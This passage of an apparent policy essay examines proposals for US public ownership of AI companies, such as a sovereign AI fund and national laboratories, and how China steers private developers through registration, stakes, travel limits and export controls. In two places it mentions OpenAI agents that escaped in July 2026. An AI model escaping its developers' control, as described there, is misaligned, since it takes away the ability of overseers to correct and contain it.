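| 5% with votes | $1 billion | About $3 | Could tip a close election for one director |
| 50% without votes | $10 billion | About $29 | None |
| 50% with votes | $10 billion | About $29 | Five directors, who could block the run but not order it |
| One "golden share" with a veto | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Could block the run if the veto covers it |

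With exactly half the votes, the public would be one vote short of a majority, but it would usually win shareholder votes because many investors don't take part. If the owners of 80% of the private shares voted, the public would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or 56%.

The US government already has holdings that give it a financial interest and holdings that give it control. When it took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it got a financial interest with little control. Its golden share in U.S. Steel lets the president veto decisions such as moving the company's headquarters, but gives the government no share of the profits.

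The dividends in this example are far below what Sanders promises. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. At the same payout rate, the 5% stake in OpenAI would give each person about $6.

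But the fund might not have the cash. Under the bill, no payout can require it to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Because private shareholders would receive as much as the public, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Lichtenberg. The commission could choose to sell shares, but the public would then own less than half. The $7 trillion estimate also uses current share prices, which would probably fall if investors expected government directors to put other goals ahead of profit.

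### National laboratories from failed companies

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would wait for the two companies to fail before nationalizing them. They argue that frontier models lose their value within months and that rivals give away models nearly as good. Investors might therefore conclude that neither company will ever make enough money.

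If that happened, the government would split each company in two. National laboratories under congressional oversight would develop the models, and public utilities would run the computers, much as some cities supply water and electricity. The laboratories would aim for useful AI instead of AGI, and would limit training according to its costs and public benefits. Researchers would earn civil service pay.

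Waiting would make nationalization much cheaper, because the government could buy a bankrupt company's models and equipment for a fraction of their earlier price. Keeping the staff would be harder because, as Schneier and Sanders accept, the best researchers could leave for much higher pay at Google and Meta if those companies survived. The plan doesn't ban private AGI work, so public laboratories with modest aims might operate alongside companies still racing to build AGI.

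Readers of Schneier's blog objected that taxpayers would be rescuing a bad investment and that other companies would buy anything valuable. The proposal had already called for no golden parachutes for executives or investors. It would still need its own funding, because S. 4825 would not allow the public's AI fund to rescue a failing company. A laboratory whose products could not cover their costs would depend on Congress for funding every year.

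### Objections from Sacks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already happening. According to Ma, he feared that a government AI could rewrite history, watch Americans and make access to services depend on approved behavior. He expected officials to use it against conservatives.

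Sanders argues that a few billionaires already make the important decisions about AI, and that the public should be able to block harmful ones. His proposed commission has some protection against partisan control, but a party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress could get around it. Its leaders would write all the lists and could fill the remaining three seats with friendly independents. The limits on removing commissioners might not hold either, since in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove similarly protected members of other agencies while their lawsuits continued.

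Sacks's objection is much weaker against a small non-voting stake, which would give officials no new power over what a model tells people. Officials can also pressure a company without owning any of it, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

*The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that the same government would be regulator, customer and shareholder. It predicts that a share in the profits will inevitably become a share in running the companies. Sanders could accept this prediction, because he wants the public to help run the companies. Supporters of Trump's version could answer by proposing non-voting shares, but they would have to trust the president not to influence the companies through the government's other powers.

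The American Action Forum, which also favors free markets, worries about government representatives with the same goals sitting on the boards of competing companies. S. 4825 bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, but the forum doubts that anyone could enforce this. The prohibition is also a problem for people who want slower AI development. A shareholder that owned half of every developer could ask them all to pause together, so that none lost ground to another. The bill would probably make that illegal, even though Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down.

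### A government that profits from the companies it regulates

A government that owned shares in AI companies would lose money whenever its restrictions reduced their value. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help the company grow.

The incentive would be much stronger with Sanders's fund. Suppose Congress considered a ban on frontier training that would cut the fund's value by 40%. The public would lose $2.8 trillion, and the annual payment would fall from about $1,030 a person to $620. People would notice the smaller payment but not the catastrophe that the ban might have prevented. Creating the fund first could therefore make Sanders's own superintelligence ban harder to pass.

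His office says the companies would bear any losses, not the federal government. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the payments would still lose income.

The government already profits from successful companies through taxes. It collects $21 on every $100 of a corporation's taxable profit, and a 5% stake would add at most about $4 from the remaining $79. A small stake would therefore only slightly increase the government's existing financial interest in a profitable company's success. The stake would matter more in a company that makes losses. Such a company pays little or no income tax, but the government's shares in it could lose value on the day a regulator opened an investigation.

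Sandler writes in *State Capitalism in America* that three federal departments have also bought shares in companies while openly promising to use state power to raise their value. According to the American Action Forum, if the government bought shares in AI developers, it would for the first time own part of an industry's most dominant companies, and it might protect them from new competitors. The Atomic Energy Commission struggled to regulate private reactors impartially even though it only promoted them and owned no shares in the companies.

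Giving up votes would not remove this conflict, because the shares would still lose value. The ethics rules in S. 4825 would not remove it either, because they stop commissioners from owning AI shares but still let Congress spend the fund's money. Taxing AI profits in cash and investing the money in many other industries would help more. Alaska does something similar with its oil revenue, so its fund doesn't depend on the success of a few oil companies. With a cash tax, however, the public would have no vote in AI companies, and future payments into the fund would still depend on those companies' profits.

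Bostrom considers the same incentive an advantage. He wants politicians and wealthy people around the world to own AGI shares because they would then oppose nationalization. But they would have the same reason to oppose a ban. The US government would keep its legal power to halt development, but a halt could lose money for the officials who had to order it and for many of their voters. A government that might want to stop AGI work would do better to set the conditions for a halt before it accepts any shares.

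## How China's government directs private AI companies

China's government has wider powers over business than any American administration, yet private companies build most of the country's leading AI models. The government decides which models the public may use, owns small stakes with special rights in some companies, and increasingly controls which people and technologies may leave the country, but few of these powers affect how companies train their models.

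### Who builds China's leading models

In June 2026 Chinese officials began closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) among the companies involved. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are also among the leading developers. None of the six is a state-owned enterprise, though some have state investors. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that its founder also ran.

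State-backed laboratories were more prominent a few years ago. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry support, announced WuDao 2.0, a model with ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. Tang Jie, who led the work, had helped found Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who contributed to it, later founded Moonshot. State laboratories still train models, but they also build on the companies' work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory based its 2025 scientific model, Intern-S1, on a language model from Alibaba. State laboratories have contributed to the frontier mainly through the people they trained, shared research and testing.

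The Cairo Review explains why Beijing leaves so much to companies. Officials want AI to spread through the whole economy, and they rely on young engineers, commercial customers and fierce competition among several cities to make that happen. If they took over a laboratory, its best researchers might leave and its work might slow, even if it had privileged access to state computers. Officials can also usually get what they want from a company without owning it.

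Regulation has often helped the industry too. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) argues that China's AI rules give the public little protection and serve partly to signal official support and coordinate investment.

### Registration before public release

China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and synthetic media in 2022, and drafted rules for generative AI in 2023 (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Under the final version of the 2023 rules, a company that offers the public a chatbot that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after officials approved it.

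China's registration rules apply only to models that companies offer to the public, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without registering it. A Chinese system like the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 could therefore fall outside these rules.

China's rules influence how companies build models for the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful, including material that challenges the political system. Officials also restrict products after release. Some large platforms suspended features that let AI agents play human-like characters while they waited for a review under newer rules, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region*.

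In April 2026 ten government agencies issued trial rules for ethical review of AI science and technology that also cover research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The rules build on a system in which institutions mainly review their own work, so they are much weaker than requiring a license to train AI models. China has no general AI law. The national legislature included one in its plans for 2025 and 2026 but had released no official draft when Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* appeared.

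### Shares, money and computing power

In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received the right to appoint one of its three directors. An ordinary investor with 1% would have almost no influence. The subsidiary held licenses for video and news apps, and the board seat mainly gave officials more influence over what those apps published. A director can also question budgets and senior appointments, which could affect how the company builds models, but no state director is known to have stopped a training run.

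Public money affects AI development more directly. In March 2025, investors including a fund owned by the city of Hangzhou put more than 1 billion yuan (about $137 million) into Zhipu. The investment helped a young company, but it would cover Anthropic's current compute spending for just over a day.

The state's larger contribution may be computing power. The Cairo Review reports that the agency overseeing centrally owned enterprises is pressing them to invest in computing and support open-source work. The current five-year plan also provides for government purchases of computing services and a national system to monitor and allocate capacity. Centrally owned enterprises can also train models themselves; in 2024, China Telecom announced a trillion-parameter model trained entirely on Chinese chips. If chips became scarcer, officials could favor some developers by giving them more time on state-owned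 computers, without banning the others.

### Limits on researchers' travel

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad. Beijing had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, according to ThePrint, which carried the report. Officials had reportedly begun by advising AI executives in March 2025 to avoid the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

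By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip-making executives also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. Officials planned to restrict more people, according to InternetUA's *They Fear Technology Leaks* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many travel requests it refuses.

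Beijing has also published rules that, since September 15, have let officials bar people from leaving the country if they suspect them of breaking export or technology-trade rules "in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security" (China Daily, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, 2026).

Travel limits restrict the transfer of knowledge abroad and, at least for now, help Chinese companies keep the people who build their models. Bloomberg's reporting raises the possibility that ambitious engineers will leave early in their careers, before they are important enough for anyone to stop them.

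### The export controls of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public had until November 15 to comment.

The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies, including methods for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict the export of the other 26, such as AI tools that help find security flaws. Xie and Huang's *Ministry of Commerce Explains the Revised Export Catalogue* (2026), the state news agency's report, explains how the rules would apply to different ways of selling a model abroad. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the proposed ban on exporting models trained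 with sensitive data.

| Action by a Chinese developer | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use a restricted model through a website, an app or a connection to the developer's servers | Outside the controls on exporting models |
| The developer installs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Covered, but can qualify for an automatic license |
| The developer installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Covered, and generally needs an ordinary license |
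| The developer releases restricted technology as open source | Covered, with an automatic license |
| The developer exports the core technology of a model trained on the state's key sensitive data | Banned |

The controls would therefore affect transfer abroad while leaving companies free to build and release at home. They would not apply to technology already in the public domain. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, was available to download when the ministries made their proposal (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

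One part took effect immediately and applies until the revised list is final. It requires companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or come under foreign control. The last condition covers deals like Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents. Beijing had already ordered the companies to undo that deal, but officials would now learn of a similar one before it closed.

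DeepSeek and MiniMax used the new process within a week. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes the result as state approval, citing a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The ministry's announcement requires only that companies register details such as the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, and it gives no grounds for refusal. But MiniMax registered forthcoming models as well as recent ones, according to Cailianshe's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration for AI Models Going Abroad* (2026). This gives the ministry advance notice of a release, and a company that depends on official goodwill would probably respond to an informal objection.

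The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. That fits the ban on malicious code, but the same list includes 12 solar manufacturing technologies, so protecting Chinese industry is another aim. Officials consulted the main companies beforehand, according to CCTV News' *Ministry of Commerce Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Export Catalogue* (2026). Gradient Flow reported in the summer that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and the published proposal is much closer to light registration.

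### What might lead either government to take over

The Cairo Review lists five developments that could make Beijing consider harder measures:

- an indispensable laboratory resists official guidance
- a model causes a serious security or political incident
- war or an acute crisis begins, for instance over Taiwan
- American laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China relies on companies whose interests differ from the state's
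- Beijing loses control of computing power, perhaps because companies depend on foreign clouds or investors

Even then, it expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access and control of chips before any formal seizure. It names four events that could prompt Washington to act: a model with widely recognized dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials discover too late, military dependence on private models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

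The US government has already faced milder versions of the first three triggers with Mythos, the escape of OpenAI's agents, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. None led to a takeover, and in the Anthropic dispute officials excluded the company they depended on. The triggers are more useful for identifying when officials will demand more control than for predicting nationalization.

The Chinese list has a similar weakness. Mythos could count as the American advance described in the fourth trigger, but Beijing's visible response in the following months was to restrict travel and exports. The fifth trigger also needs qualifying, because the October proposal offers automatic licenses to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centers abroad. Officials therefore seem to worry more about foreign control of the machines than about their location.

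The account is persuasive on one general point, that China can direct its companies closely enough to have little need to own them. But like Cheng and Katzke's account of soft nationalization, it is hard to disprove, because "tighter licensing" and "deeper party-state embedding" could describe almost any Chinese policy of the past decade.

### What the case means for a private-only ban

A ban on private AGI work alone would restrict model development, the stage that China's controls affect least. China's approach suggests that a government can address the dangers of criminals misusing released models or rivals copying them while companies keep training new ones. China's rules offer much less help against losing control of a model inside the laboratory.

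China also offers some evidence that a state needs more than money and legal power to build advanced AI itself. Its government has public laboratories, state-owned computing companies and strong influence over where scientists work, but still relies on private developers for most of its best models. This evidence is limited because Beijing has not tried to replace the companies. It also wants AI to advance quickly, while many supporters of a ban do not.

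Other countries would have trouble copying some of China's methods. A ban on private AGI work in the United States would leave researchers free to take jobs elsewhere, and American courts would probably not let officials keep engineers and their children in the country because of what the engineers know. A democratic government would have to persuade researchers to stay by offering good jobs in the state laboratory or in permitted private work.

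### Whether China would gain from a unilateral ban

Opponents of an American ban, such as Gary Marcus, say it would hand the lead to China. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading Chinese company was about six months behind. Chinese companies already have strong models, many free to download. The Cairo Review argues that unpredictable American restrictions, like the temporary limits on Fable 5, make those models more attractive abroad. If American companies could not release new models at all, that advantage would grow.

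China's gain from an American ban on advanced AI development would depend on who the ban covered. Suppose Chinese companies are six months behind and both countries otherwise advance at the same pace. If the United States alone banned both private and state development, China would catch up after six months and then pull ahead. If it banned only private development, an American state laboratory might take over the companies' chips and engineers and resume work after one month, leaving the United States five months ahead. If hiring and security clearances took nine months, China would be three months ahead when the state laboratory started.

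Chinese progress might also slow without American models to learn from. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers through fake accounts and training their own models on them. According to InternetUA, China's internet regulator was checking in September whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Claude. Imitating a model helps a company catch up with it but is less useful for surpassing it. Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips and much less revenue than their American rivals.

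However, an American ban could ease China's chip shortage. If American developers stopped buying chips for training, Nvidia would need other customers and would press Washington to allow more sales to China. S. 5493 would direct the government to use export controls, but officials would have to enforce them just as the chip industry was losing its largest buyers.

China would probably gain sales and relative ability from a long American halt that it did not join. It might gain little if the halt were short or if the United States quickly transferred the work to a capable state laboratory. Whether China benefited from a lead would depend on its ability to control the systems it built.

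### Whether China would centralize in response

A second claim is that China would respond to an American ban by merging its AI developers into a state project. China could gain from the ban without doing this, because its private companies could catch up on their own. If China did centralize, it might gain less, for the same reasons that Beijing has left the laboratories in private hands.

China's response would also depend on the type of American ban. A private-only ban would put American AGI work under the government, perhaps in secret, and Beijing would have good reason to see it as a weapons program, which is close to the fourth Chinese trigger. The Cairo Review says that Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of the company's engineers at the National Security Agency, as signs that Washington will put security ahead of a company's values.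 A universal ban would remove the American project that China might want to match, so Beijing would have less reason to give up a system that was working, though it might doubt that the ban was genuine.

China's government can act quickly against an industry. In July 2021 it ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects to become nonprofits, which destroyed most of a large private industry. It also built its atomic bomb through a central state program, although that program had no private industry to replace.

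In 2026, by contrast, Chinese officials consulted AI companies on export rules, made open-source releases easy to license and left the developers in private hands, while Washington moved closer to American developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that mid-level officials, academics and company researchers had shaped earlier AI rules through long debate. That process makes a sudden takeover less likely in ordinary times, but top leaders can override it, as the tutoring order showed.

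The evidence here is indirect, because no country has banned private AGI work and Beijing has published no plan for responding to such a ban. Centralization seems a real possibility after an American ban on private work alone, and less likely after a universal ban. In either case, Beijing would probably start with the controls it already has, such as by reserving state computing power for a few favored companies.

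### What outsiders cannot see

The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in the country's military industry, and contrasts them with OpenAI and Anthropic. That finding is limited because China's military contracts and disputes are mostly not public, while the Pentagon's partly are. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, but the US government did not publish proof. China's military could also download DeepSeek's models and use them without the company's help, so finding them on a military computer would not prove that the company was involved.

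The proposed export ban covers AI agents that serve national defense and core government work, as well as models trained on the state's key sensitive data. Officials may already have such systems, or they may have listed them before any existed. The proposal contains no information on who builds them, how capable they are, or whether private engineers take part.

Satellite images and trade records give outsiders some idea of how much computing power China has, but not of what the chips are training. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company's best model is the one it has released, or whether officials have received a copy of the weights. An American government considering a unilateral ban would have to estimate China's position mostly from its public models, so it could underestimate a secret state project's progress by months.
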